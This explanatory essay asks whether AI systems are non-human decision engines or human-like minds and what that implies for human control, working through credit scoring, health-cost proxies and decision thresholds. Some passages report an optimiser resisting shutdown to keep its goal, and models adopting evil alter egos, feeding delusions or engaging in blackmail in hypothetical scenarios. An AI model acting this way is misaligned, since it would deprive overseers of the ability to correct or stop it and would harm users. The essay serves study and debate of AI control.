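# Whether AI should be understood as a non-human decision engine, and what that means for human control

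## What do "decision engine", "human-like mind" and "human control" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad term for computer systems that do work people once thought required human intelligence, such as translating a letter, recognising a face or deciding who gets credit. Researchers, companies and the public disagree about what these systems are. One view is that an AI system is a decision engine, which turns input data into a choice or recommendation through a fitted calculation and can be described without reference to human thoughts or feelings. Another view is that it has, or nearly has, a human-like mind, meaning that beliefs, aims and character like a person's explain what it does. Such a mind need not be conscious. The dispute matters in practice because people hand decisions to these systems and want to keep control of what follows.

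Delegation means handing all or part of a decision to a machine or another person. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes a case from July 2015, when a man in his thirties from a rural area tried to buy building materials online on credit. Svea Ekonomi, a lender doing business in Finland, delegated to a scoring service. The man had no record of missed payments, so the service rated him on his gender, age, first language and place of residence, with points that depended on how common bad credit records were in each group. Nobody looked at his income, and the lender refused the loan. The refusal can be described as a calculation, in which his points added up to too few, or as a judgement, in which the software thought he was a risky borrower.

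The second description is misleading in this case, although most people would understand it at once. It suggests that something had considered this particular man, when the score contained nothing about his income. The calculation also shows that he would have got the loan had he been a woman or a Swedish speaker, which a tribunal later objected to. In April 2018 the tribunal prohibited the method as discrimination and set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, reports that the Finnish ombudsman who brought the case called the ruling the first legal decision on discrimination in automated credit, and added that the procedure itself was not exceptional.

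The calculation may not always be the better description. The formula for a score based on four facts about a person fits on a page, but the systems behind current chatbots contain billions of numbers, and nobody can predict what one will write by reading those numbers.

### Some terms from machine learning

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. It takes in data and produces a score, a label or a piece of text. Training sets the numbers automatically. A program runs the model on many examples, measures how far the output is from the one the developers wanted, changes the numbers slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats. The trained model fits the examples much as a statistician's line fits a scatter of points.

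The objective is the quantity that developers build or train a system to increase or reduce, such as the number of wrong predictions about who will repay. It is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one people care about. Svea Ekonomi needed to know whether this applicant would pay, but the score used the payment records of people who resembled him. An optimiser is a system that searches for whatever action scores best on its objective. A trained model need not be an optimiser, because the search for good numbers can end when training does, as it does for a credit score.

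A language model is a network that developers train to predict text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the network learns to predict what comes next in a large body of documents. In post-training, developers take dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the network so that the Assistant's replies come closer to what the developers want. This training produces a character, the Assistant persona. Marks and his co-authors, who work at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, distinguish the network from this character. They think it risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the character, as readers do with a character in a novel.

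An agent is a system whose actions are best explained by the outcomes they bring about. It need not be human-like. In the industry, "AI agent" usually means a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools, such as a web browser or a company's files, so that it can take many steps towards a task without a person approving each one.

### Four questions that the dispute runs together

People who argue about whether AI is human-like are often answering different questions. The question may be how the system works inside, which way of thinking about it best predicts its behaviour, whether it experiences anything, or which words people should use for it.

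How a system works, how best to predict it and how to describe it are separate questions, as a chess program shows. The program compares positions by calculation, but the easiest way to predict its next move is to suppose that it "wants" to protect its queen. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) takes this example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who gave the name "intentional stance" to predicting a thing by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Freire and colleagues stress that adopting the stance assumes nothing about the thing's real nature. Whether a manual should say "wants" depends on who will read it and what they might wrongly infer.

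These questions are harder to answer for language models, but they are still separate. Marks and colleagues grant that these networks are very different from human brains and that their training is unlike human learning, but they find the assistants' behaviour strikingly human-like. These observations are compatible because the first is about the networks' internal workings and the second is about predicting what the assistants do.

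Freire and colleagues report two surveys on whether AI systems have subjective experience. In a 2020 poll of professional philosophers, about 3% accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, and about 82% rejected it or leaned against it. In a more recent survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, rising to 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. These numbers measure little more than opinion, since no theory of consciousness is generally accepted, and the philosophers answered before the current generation of chatbots appeared. Knowing whether a system has experiences also wouldn't settle how best to predict its behaviour. A system with no feelings could still be easiest to predict as a character with aims.

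Some researchers want to call the text that a language model produces before its answer "intermediate computations" instead of "reasoning", because "reasoning" suggests a deliberating mind. Freire and colleagues sympathise, but they allow mental terms as shorthand if the writer makes clear how far the comparison goes.

### Mistakes in both directions

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits to something that is not human, and people do it easily. One evolutionary explanation that Freire and colleagues review is that mistaking a predator for a wind-blown bush was far more dangerous for our ancestors than the reverse. Language strengthens this tendency, since until recently nearly all fluent conversation came from people. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the impression of a mind behind human-sounding text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.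 They use the term to mark a possible gap between how strong the impression is and how good the evidence is, and add that it does not make every psychological description of an AI system wrong.

The opposite error, anthropectomy, is denying human-like traits to a non-human without adequate reason. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss introduced the word in 2014 for a bias in research on animals. In statistical terms, anthropomorphism is a false positive and anthropectomy is a false negative. A researcher who guards against only one will tend to commit the other. For example, a researcher who guards only against anthropomorphism might assume that a trait is absent and then treat a failure to find it as proof.

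Freire and colleagues conclude that current evidence does not warrant attributing a human-like mind to AI systems, but they point out that this does not settle whether an artificial system could have some substantially non-human form of mentality. The usual argument leaves out this possibility. Such a mind would be hard to detect, because we usually look for minds by comparing a thing's behaviour with our own, and that comparison may be unreliable for a mind unlike ours. Freire and colleagues leave the question open and ask for evidence before attributing either kind of mind. The claim that AI does not think like a person is therefore compatible with AI having no mind at all or having one very different from ours.

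### Three pictures of AI

Marks and colleagues start from three common views of what an AI assistant is, which we can call the shallow calculator, the alien optimiser and the human-like character. They say the right way to make an assistant useful and safe differs a good deal between these views.

If a system is a shallow calculator, a rigid program that matches new inputs to patterns in its training data, people can control it largely by inspecting it. They can check which inputs it uses, test where it fails and limit it to jobs it does well. The Finnish tribunal took this approach to the credit score, examining the factors, finding them unlawful and prohibiting the method. When a calculator does harm, it is usually because people chose poor inputs or relied on it where they should not have.

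An alien optimiser has goals it acquired in training, pursues them in ways people cannot understand, and can search for the actions that serve them best. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the reasoning of those who fear a superintelligence of this kind, meaning one far more capable than people. They argue that most goals would require abundant energy and computing equipment, so the system would eventually divert resources from human use. They also argue that switching it on before solving alignment, the problem of making its aims match human ones, would be irreversible because nobody could then regain control or change its goals. The argument does not require malice or any other human feeling, but it does depend on strong assumptions about what the system can do and how steadily it pursues a goal. A credit-scoring system meets none of these assumptions, and researchers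 disagree about whether future systems will.

The calculator and the alien optimiser are both non-human, but they have very different implications for human control. An operator can switch off a calculator that gives bad results. An optimiser capable enough to foresee being switched off would have a reason to prevent it, since it cannot reach its goal once it is off. Someone who infers that AI will stay under human control because it is not human-like is assuming that it resembles the calculator. Freire and colleagues offer the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue specified goals with some autonomy while its objectives and conditions of use remain grounded in human design. The term suits many present products, but it does not avoid the choice between the two pictures. Its definition assumes that the objectives stay as people set them, which believers in the alien optimiser doubt.

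Marks and colleagues favour the remaining picture, a human-like character, for AI assistants, though they are unsure how complete an account it gives. On this picture, developers control an assistant by shaping its character in training, and people predict its behaviour by asking what the Assistant, as a character, would do. *Persona selection model*, Anthropic's shorter presentation of the idea, adds that human-like behaviour appears to be the default and that the company would not know how to train an assistant that lacked it. This is a developer's report on its own methods, and it concerns chat assistants, so it gives no reason to think that a credit-scoring system has a character.

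A human-like character does not guarantee human control either. People deceive and disobey, and so do characters in the books that language models learn from. A model may also stop acting in its usual character. Anthropic's *Assistant axis* describes models that are normally helpful and professional but sometimes adopt evil alter egos, feed a user's delusions or engage in blackmail in hypothetical scenarios. The claim that an AI is human-like and the claim that it is under human control therefore need separate evidence.

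### What control consists of, and how delegation threatens it

Human control means people's ability to set a system's aims, to know what it is doing, and to correct or stop it. With an office thermostat, for example, someone chooses 20°C, a thermometer shows whether the room stays near it, and anyone can turn the dial or cut the power. People still control the temperature even though the thermostat makes every decision about when to heat.

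Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, who also use the thermostat, define control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Whoever is in control must be able to set and reset goals, and needs a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. They add two further conditions: enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and lower-level goals that agree with higher-level ones. The three parts of human control correspond to goal-setting, sensing and intervention in this scheme. Decision-making is the step that delegation hands over, and handing it over puts the other three under strain. (The philosophical theory of "meaningful human control" adds conditions about who is responsible.)

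An instruction may not convey a person's aims because it leaves out most of what they take for granted. For *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, Conn (2017) interviewed researchers about the Asilomar AI Principle that people should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI. The psychologist Joshua Greene said that an employer who asks someone to solve a problem does not add that they must not murder anybody or spend all the company's money on it. With a machine that can act flexibly, he asked, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" An employee can infer the unstated limits from a shared background, and a calculator needs few such limits as long as its job is narrow. A human-like character may have absorbed some of that background from human writing, while an alien optimiser could recognise the limits but have no reason to keep to them. Greene did not think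 that people must make every small choice. Someone in charge of a walking robot need not decide where each foot lands, as long as they have chosen to leave that decision to the robot.

When people stop making a decision themselves, they lose knowledge of what goes into it. Svea Ekonomi first told the refused applicant that its decision required no justification, then referred him to a score from an outside service. In a separate case, reported in EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, the Finnish data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of its automated decisions to a person who had complained. CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), from the US federal consumer finance regulator, likewise held that a lender's stated reasons must describe the factors it actually scored. Lenders can follow such rules only if they know what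 goes into their decisions, and they do not always know. FIN-FSA's *Supervision release 8 April 2026* (2026), from Finland's financial regulator, found that some lenders had not assessed whether the criteria in their scoring models were lawful under equality legislation.

Even when information is available, people may not pay attention to it. John Havens, who led an engineering body's work on the ethics of autonomous systems, told Conn that the most dangerous arrangement is for people to sit beside a system that works 99% of the time, because they stop watching and struggle to refocus when it fails. A related weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

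The power to correct or stop a system depends on time. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in the same set of interviews, argued that people are too slow to intervene in events such as algorithmic trading and cannot keep thousands of variables in mind. Speed was not the problem with the Finnish credit score, yet correction still took two years and nine months from the refusal to the tribunal's order. The lender could have stopped relying on the score on any day of that period, while the applicant could only complain, so how much control people had depends on which people one means. Chin and colleagues insist that any claim about control should specify who has it and at what level.

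## Who says that machines became intelligent without thinking like people, and why?

### Weizenbaum and McDermott

The idea that computers reach decisions without thinking as people do is older than today's machine learning. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist in a patient's first interview. *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979) recounts that Weizenbaum saw the program as the solution to a limited problem and thought a general solution impossible, because everyday talk depends too much on context. Many people took ELIZA for a general solution anyway, and some users thought it was intelligent. This worried Weizenbaum, and he began to question the direction of his field.

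In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum (1976) distinguished deciding, a computation that a programmer can eventually write down, from choosing, which comes from judgement and considers non-mathematical factors such as emotions. A program that compares a loan applicant's points with a cut-off is deciding. A loan officer is choosing if they see the same points but make an exception because they remember that the applicant has just been through a divorce.

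In the passages that Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these might be correct. He objected that computers would reach them on grounds no human being should accept. Since nobody knows how to make computers wise, he wrote, we "ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". His practical worry was that large AI programs are incomprehensible. *What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Someone may know how Deep Blue works and still not know the reason for a particular move.

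In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) argued that empirical evidence of results should be a significant part of any assessment of computers as decision-makers. A good record would answer doubts about competence, but not Weizenbaum's objection to the grounds of a decision. The Finnish tribunal's objection to the credit score was similar to Weizenbaum's, since its ruling depended on the factors used in the score, regardless of how accurate the score was.

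Also in 1976, the AI researcher Drew McDermott made a narrower complaint in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He said his colleagues gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL, then treated these "wishful mnemonics" as evidence of what the parts did. He suggested changing a name like UNDERSTAND to G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that the procedure understood something. Renaming removes one bad reason for thinking that a program understands, though it can't show that the program doesn't.

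### Cristianini's three shortcuts

Weizenbaum and McDermott were writing mostly about programs whose rules people had typed in. Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, makes the fullest case that systems that learn can be intelligent without thinking like people. His thesis is the subtitle of *The Shortcut* (Cristianini, 2023), *Why Intelligent Machines Do Not Think Like Us*. He defines intelligence as the ability to do the right thing in unfamiliar situations. In a summary of the book, *To understand AI's problems look at the shortcuts taken to create it* (Cristianini, 2023), he adds that intelligence has more to do with chickens crossing the road safely than with writing poetry. He also counts software that recommends a new book to a reader as intelligent.

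The definition is common in the field. *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI* quotes a very similar version from 1991 by James Albus, whose paper Cristianini lists in the bibliography of *The Shortcut*, and points out that such definitions treat intelligence as nothing more than intelligent behaviour. This makes half of Cristianini's thesis easy to prove, because if "intelligent" just means "behaves successfully", a machine can be intelligent without thinking like a person, just as a chicken can. The other half, that today's machines do not in fact think like us, is harder to prove, and for this he relies on history.

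*Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence* (Cristianini, 2019) describes how early AI researchers looked for the principles behind language, vision and reasoning so that they could program them into machines. They worked like space engineers, who understand the physics before they build the rocket. Decades of this work produced no viable translation or vision systems. Researchers then found three ways around the problem.

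One was to use statistical patterns in place of rules. Cristianini credits Frederick Jelinek, whose group at IBM worked on speech recognition and translation, as probably the first to make this succeed with language. A simple statistical language model of the kind Jelinek's group used estimates the probability of the next word by counting. If "cup of" occurs 1,000 times in a collection of text and "cup of tea" occurs 300 times, then the model gives "tea" a probability of 300/1,000, or 0.3, after "cup of". To translate a French sentence *f*, the IBM method looked for the English sentence *e* with the largest value of

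P(*e*) × P(*f* | *e*)

where P(*e*) is the probability of *e* as a piece of English and P(*f* | *e*) is the probability of the French sentence given that English one. Both numbers came from counts in existing text, and nobody had to write down a grammar of either language. Jelinek joked that "Whenever I fire a linguist, our systems performance goes up". By 2009, according to a paper that Cristianini quotes, translation systems consisted mostly of large tables of memorised phrases. Their designers added general rules only where these beat memorising, for instance with dates and numbers.

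*The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives much the same account but adds that early learning systems could not deal with raw data, so people had to turn it into "features", the properties that an algorithm could work with. People therefore still put in some of their own understanding by hand, as somebody did when choosing the four facts for the Finnish credit score.

Statistical methods need many examples, which are expensive to produce. The next shortcut was to use data that already existed, known as data "from the wild", especially from the web. People translate documents every day for their own reasons, and each translation is a ready-made pair of input and output. But people don't routinely label every word in a text by its part of speech, so those labels have to come from skilled annotators, who are slow and often disagree.

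A system also needs a measure of success. Asking users for feedback bothers them, so designers began to watch what they did instead. Cristianini cites a 1996 search engine whose designers recorded which results people clicked as a proxy for relevance, reasoning that someone who has read a detailed abstract will probably click on what is relevant. Recommender systems later adopted the technique, and the aim moved from satisfying users towards persuading them. Software that counts clicks cannot distinguish a preference from a weakness. In 2022 a British coroner partly blamed an algorithm for the death of Molly Russell, who was 14, because it had shown her harmful material that she had not asked for.

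Cristianini's favourite example of competence that nobody programmed into a machine is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. In 2016, after playing more games than would fit into a human lifetime, AlphaGo showed that it could beat all its creators in ways they could not explain. Ada Lovelace, by contrast, had written in the 19th century that a computing machine could do only what we know how to order it to perform. In AIhub's *Interview with Nello Cristianini* (2023), he describes the field's general attitude as "knowing what to do, and not knowing why".

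### Platforms as social machines

Cristianini does not think the intelligence of a recommender system is in its algorithm, since a company can change the algorithm without users noticing. *The social turn of artificial intelligence* (Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman, 2021) uses the term "social machine" for a machine whose parts include people, who interact through an interface that limits what they can do. An assembly line is an old example.

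A more recent example is the ESP game, in which two strangers look at the same picture online and score if they type the same word. They cannot communicate, so the best strategy is to type the most obvious description. The players don't need to know it, but the system as a whole accumulates labelled pictures, which are valuable for training other software. Cristianini and colleagues report that 5,000 people could label more than 400 million images in a month this way.

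Large platforms work on a similar principle with far more people; Facebook reported 1.9 billion daily users in June 2021. YouTube records what each person watches, for how long, and which suggestions they ignore, then uses this record to choose what to show them and others. Cristianini and colleagues call a system like this an autonomous agent. It makes choices that do better than chance at bringing about some outcome, such as more time spent watching, and no user can control it. They compare it to an ant colony and say that it has no "homunculus", or little person inside who is in charge. The argument does not depend on the system having beliefs or desires. Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019), in *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, say that people use such language about autonomous agents "for convenience and not necessity".

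They identify such a system's goal by following the cyberneticist Stafford Beer, whose slogan was that the purpose of a system is what it does. For example, banks adopted credit scoring to streamline decisions, but borrowers began to change their behaviour to protect their scores, so regulating consumers became part of its purpose, whatever the banks intended. The slogan is a useful corrective to mission statements, but taken literally it would make every effect a purpose. A platform also uses a lot of electricity, which no one considers its goal, so somebody still has to identify which effects explain the system's choices.

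The social machine also complicates the claim that machines do not think like us. A platform gets its users to make small judgements for which no algorithm exists, then combines the results. The whole system may be nothing like a person, but it includes a good deal of human thinking.

### Floridi's agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, would accept much of Cristianini's description but not the word "intelligent". He called his 2023 paper on ChatGPT and similar models *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*. In his view, AI has separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent. He often uses the example of a dishwasher, which cleans plates very well but not in the way a person would. It can do so because people have built a suitable environment around it, with racks, hot water and a door that shuts, which Floridi calls "enveloping".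 He thinks much of AI's success has the same explanation, because we have filled the world with data and sensors that let such machines work well.

When Microsoft's chatbot Tay started posting Nazi slogans in 2016, Floridi explained that it had soaked up what users sent it, like a paper towel. The slogans did not come from a bad character in the machine.

Floridi and Cristianini disagree less than their titles suggest, since both hold that a machine can choose actions that achieve a goal without having a human mind. Cristianini calls that ability intelligence, while Floridi reserves the word for something more. The dishwasher is a weak comparison for a chatbot, though, because a dishwasher fails outside its envelope, whereas people use chatbots for jobs that nobody prepared for them. Floridi could answer that the web is the envelope, since it contains text about nearly everything. But if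 an envelope can be that large, we can no longer infer much from it about what the machine inside lacks.

### Does a system's origin show how it works?

Cristianini argues that because engineers gave up modelling human thought, the machines they built do not think like us. The premise is well supported, but the conclusion does not follow from it, because quite different processes may arrive at the same solution if a problem has few good ones. Octopuses and humans, for example, evolved their eyes separately, and both ended up with a lens that focuses an image on a retina.

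Go is a better test of this argument than most. AlphaGo, the standard example of non-human competence, first learned from records of human games and only then played against itself. In 2017 its developer, DeepMind, published a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned from self-play alone. According to DeepMind, it rediscovered many of the sequences that human players had worked out over centuries, and came to prefer some new ones. Yet it was late to learn the "ladder", a capturing pattern that beginners learn almost at once. So a system trained without human data became like human players in some respects and not in others, and nobody could have worked out which from the training method.

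The inference is weaker still when people produced the data, as with language models. What people write depends on what they believe, want and feel, so a system may predict their writing better if it keeps track of some of these things. Cristianini himself cites research from 2017 that found gender and racial bias in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, based on how people use them in text. If prejudice can get from human writing into a model without a programmer putting it there, other features of human thought might too. Showing that the model handles them as a brain would takes evidence about the models themselves.

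It is no safer to infer human-like thought from human-like output. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) uses "correlationism" for the idea that a match with human data shows that a system has the properties one hopes for. Two systems can give the same answers for different reasons, and Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues collect cases of this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They use "shortcut" differently from Cristianini, to mean a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails in harder conditions. For example, an image classifier that seems to recognise cows may be relying on the grass behind them, and fail when a cow is on a beach. But Geirhos and colleagues suspect that all learning systems, including biological ones, use shortcuts. In one experiment, rats seemed to navigate a maze by colour, until researchers discovered that they were smelling the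 paint. Relying on shortcuts is therefore poor evidence that a system is unlike an animal or a person.

Cristianini can reasonably reply that he needs only a weaker conclusion. People once had reason to expect human-like machines, because engineers were trying to copy human reasoning. Engineers then stopped trying, so anyone who still expects a resemblance needs another reason. McDermott's renaming is useful in the same way. The weaker conclusion also fits the cautious wording of Cristianini's 2023 article, where he says that we should not "necessarily" expect machine intelligence to evolve towards consciousness, though he claims more in the title of his book.

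His later books suggest that he no longer thinks the machines manage without understanding. The 2023 article points out that auto-complete can guess the next word without understanding the user's goals. The publisher's abstract for *Machina Sapiens* (Cristianini, 2025) says that language models, though trained only to predict missing words, "have gained an understanding of the world" and can reason and plan. A review by Fondazione Pirelli reports that he discusses a possible size threshold beyond which performance accelerates. *Sovrumano* (Cristianini, 2025), whose title means "superhuman", asks whether machines will come to understand things that people cannot. Blurbs exaggerate, but these describe far more than auto-complete. He still regards the machines as foreign to us, and the abstract calls them "aliens", but if he now thinks they understand, he has accepted that training can produce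 something nobody set out to build.

The objection is a bigger problem for Floridi than for Weizenbaum. If no performance, however varied, would count as evidence of intelligence, Floridi needs to give another test for it. Weizenbaum can reply that a machine might process language much as people do and still lack wisdom, as many people do.

### What the authors conclude about control

Neither Weizenbaum nor Cristianini concludes that control is safe because machines are not like us. Weizenbaum's remedy is to keep certain decisions away from computers altogether, which is simple but works best before those decisions have been delegated. In the AIhub interview, Cristianini says AI is already so embedded in daily life that going back to a world without it is unthinkable. He titled the last chapter of *The Shortcut* "Regulating, Not Unplugging".

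Cristianini traces many of the present difficulties to the shortcuts. He speaks of an "ethical debt" in AI, by analogy with "technical debt", the software engineers' term for saving time now in a way that requires expensive rework later. *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence* proposes ways to clear the ethical debt.

| Shortcut | Problem it left behind | Remedy he considers |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical patterns in place of rules | Users cannot get the reasons for a decision | Require interpretable models in some fields, even if they are less accurate |
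| Data from the wild | Hidden bias; personal data used without clear consent | Certify where data came from and which uses they suit |
| Observed behaviour in place of stated intent | Systems learn to exploit weaknesses | In some fields, let systems learn only from what users deliberately tell them |

Cristianini thinks it unlikely that society will give up opaque models, or pay for training data as rigorous as clinical trials require, though he wants both options discussed for selected sectors. According to the abstract of his 2024 LSE lecture, *The shortcut*, the technical shortcuts limit what regulators can do. Italy's privacy authority ran into these limits in 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT over personal data taken from the web without a legal basis and over errors in its answers. Both objections concerned how the system fundamentally works, but the dispute ended with disclaimers and changes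 to the terms and conditions. Cristianini thought it might be a preview of later disputes.

Floridi also puts the responsibility on people, who design the machines and the environments where the machines work. He regards talk of ultraintelligent machines as a distraction from that work, although he does not think we can be complacent. His view is reassuring only if people can steer what they have built, and Cristianini and colleagues doubt that they can steer social machines. A company can give a platform a goal, such as more advertising revenue, but turning a desired overall result, such as less outrageous content, into rules for millions of users is a largely unsolved problem, except in special cases like auctions. The goal can also drift. Cristianini and Scantamburlo give the example of their own profession, where rewards for publishing led many academics to put the number of papers ahead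 of their quality. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that automation could leave operators without an effective understanding of what their machines were doing.

Cristianini and colleagues argue for all this from definitions and examples. They leave open whether the organisation that runs a platform can really control the platform's specific behaviour. Cristianini told AIhub that regulation could not be effective until the facts about recommender systems were clarified, including their effects on wellbeing, addiction and polarisation.

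## How does a data-driven system reach a decision, and which parts do people set?

### A loan application, step by step

The systems Cristianini describes vary enormously in size, but most reach a decision through the same few steps, which are easy to follow in the example of a loan.

Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past loans. Its staff choose a target, which is the outcome the system will predict. If the target is default, somebody has to define it, for example as a payment more than 90 days late within two years. Each past loan then gets a label, default or no default, and a program fits a model to the labelled loans.

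Logistic regression, a simple model that lenders have long used, adds up a weighted score and converts it into a probability. Say that training has produced this score:

*z* = −2 + 1.0 × (missed payments in the past year) − 0.5 × (years in present job)

The probability of default is then *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). An applicant with one missed payment and two years in the job has *z* = −2 + 1 − 1 = −2, so *p* is about 0.12. If the model is well calibrated, about 12 in every 100 applicants with that score will default.

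The model's work ends there. A probability of 0.12 is not a decision, and nothing in the past loans determines whether 12% is too high (though courts have had to rule on when a score counts as a decision in law). The lender needs a decision rule. If a repaid loan earns *G* and a default costs *L*, the expected value of approving is

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

which is positive when *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). With *G* = 10 and *L* = 90, the limit is 0.10. The lender refuses this applicant, because approving would lose 2 on average (0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 90). With *L* = 40 the limit is 0.20, and the same applicant gets the loan, with an expected gain of 4. The model and the applicant are exactly the same in both cases. Only somebody's estimate of the cost of a default has changed, perhaps because a manager now expects to recover more of the money.

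The action then affects what new data the lender gets. If the lender approves the loan, it will know in two years whether the applicant repaid, and can add the case to its records. If it refuses, it never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. The next model is therefore trained only on applicants approved using the previous one. If the first model overestimated the risk of some group, the lender refuses most of that group and collects little evidence of the mistake. The lender could approve a few risky applicants at random to check, but when *L* is 90 it would lose 2 on average on each loan to someone like this applicant.

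### Who chooses the costs and the limit

The general rule is to take the action with the lowest expected cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that this can mean acting as if the less probable outcome were true. For instance, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In his illustration, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, while refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 by annoying the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%, so the probability threshold can differ for every payment even when the model is the same.

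The loan formula counts only the lender's gains and losses. An applicant who would have repaid also loses something when refused, and the lender can add this loss to the formula as *H*. The limit then becomes (*G* + *H*)/(*G* + *H* + *L*). With *G* = 10, *H* = 10 and *L* = 90, it rises from 0.10 to about 0.18, and the applicant with a *p* of 0.12 gets the loan. Whether to count *H*, and at what value, is a moral or political choice that more loan data can't settle.

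Sometimes nobody chooses the limit, and the software's default applies. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation for the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that the library's two-way classifiers use a limit of 0.5 by default, which is probably not the best one for the task. In the loan formula, a limit of 0.5 implies that *G* equals *L*, so a lender who keeps the default is acting as if losing a loan were no worse than missing a profit. Its example uses German credit data in which accepting a bad borrower is five times as costly as rejecting a good one, which puts the limit at one in six.

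People set the outcome at several other points too, and they can lose control at each of them.

| What people set | In the loan example | How control can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What counts as a default | The outcome they can measure differs from the one they care about |
| Data | Which past loans the model learns from | Some groups are missing, or appear only if an earlier system approved them |
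| Costs | *G*, *L* and whether to count *H* | Those who bear a cost have no say in its size |
| Limit | The highest *p* that still gets a loan | A software default stays in place, or the costs change and the limit does not |
| Permitted actions | Approve, refuse, offer a smaller loan, ask a loan officer | The system can only refuse where a person would have asked for more information |
| Appeals | Who can reopen a case and what they can change | A reviewer can correct facts about the applicant but not the rule |

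Appeals can easily go wrong by checking only the inputs, which is the obvious step. The man whom Svea Ekonomi refused needed someone with the power to change the rule, since the facts in his score could all have been correct.

Medicine offers clear examples of how data affects a system's results. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* describes a heart-disease score from the Framingham Heart Study, which worked well for white people of European descent but overestimated the risk for groups that its data left out. Researchers calibrated a newer European score, SCORE2, to the average risk in each of four regions, but a score that is right on average can still be wrong for many people in a region. Dutch analyses found that SCORE2 performed worse for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin.

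### Health spending as a proxy for medical need

Choosing the wrong target can do harm even if the data are good and the predictions accurate. A well-known case comes from American hospitals, which run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such software is applied to about 200 million people a year.

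Outsiders can rarely examine such a tool, but for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to the inputs, predictions and objective of a widely used one. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software gave each patient a risk score, automatically identified those above the 97th percentile for the programme, and prompted doctors to consider it for those above the 55th.

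Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The software did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and was about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so predicting cost understated their need for care relative to White patients. Possible reasons for the lower spending include difficulty in getting to care, discrimination and distrust of doctors.

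The researchers estimated the effect of this by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three models of their own in the same way on the same patients, changing only the target. When the model predicted total costs, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were Black. This rose to 21.0% for avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and to 26.7% for the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the target had a smaller effect on how well the models predicted. The highest-risk patients accounted for 16.5% of all costs under the total-cost model and 12.1% under the chronic-conditions model, while their share of all active chronic conditions rose from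 10.5% to 14.8%.

This is strong evidence about the cause, because the models differed only in their target. The evidence comes from one hospital, but the manufacturer confirmed the result on 3.7 million patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84% on the manufacturer's data. That figure measures bias in the predictions, not how many patients got better care. Obermeyer and colleagues also thought that predicting costs had been a reasonable choice for a programme partly meant to save money, and it was standard in the industry. Careful people can choose a bad proxy, and here the usual accuracy checks did not reveal the problem. Doctors could add patients to the programme themselves, but they corrected only a small part of the bias.

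Later work has tried to catch such proxies earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies a method called AEquity to the same cost example. Using data from 1,024 patients, about 3% of what was available, the method could identify which of three candidate outcomes was least distorted by race. People have to propose the candidates, so the method would not help a hospital that had only thought of measuring cost.

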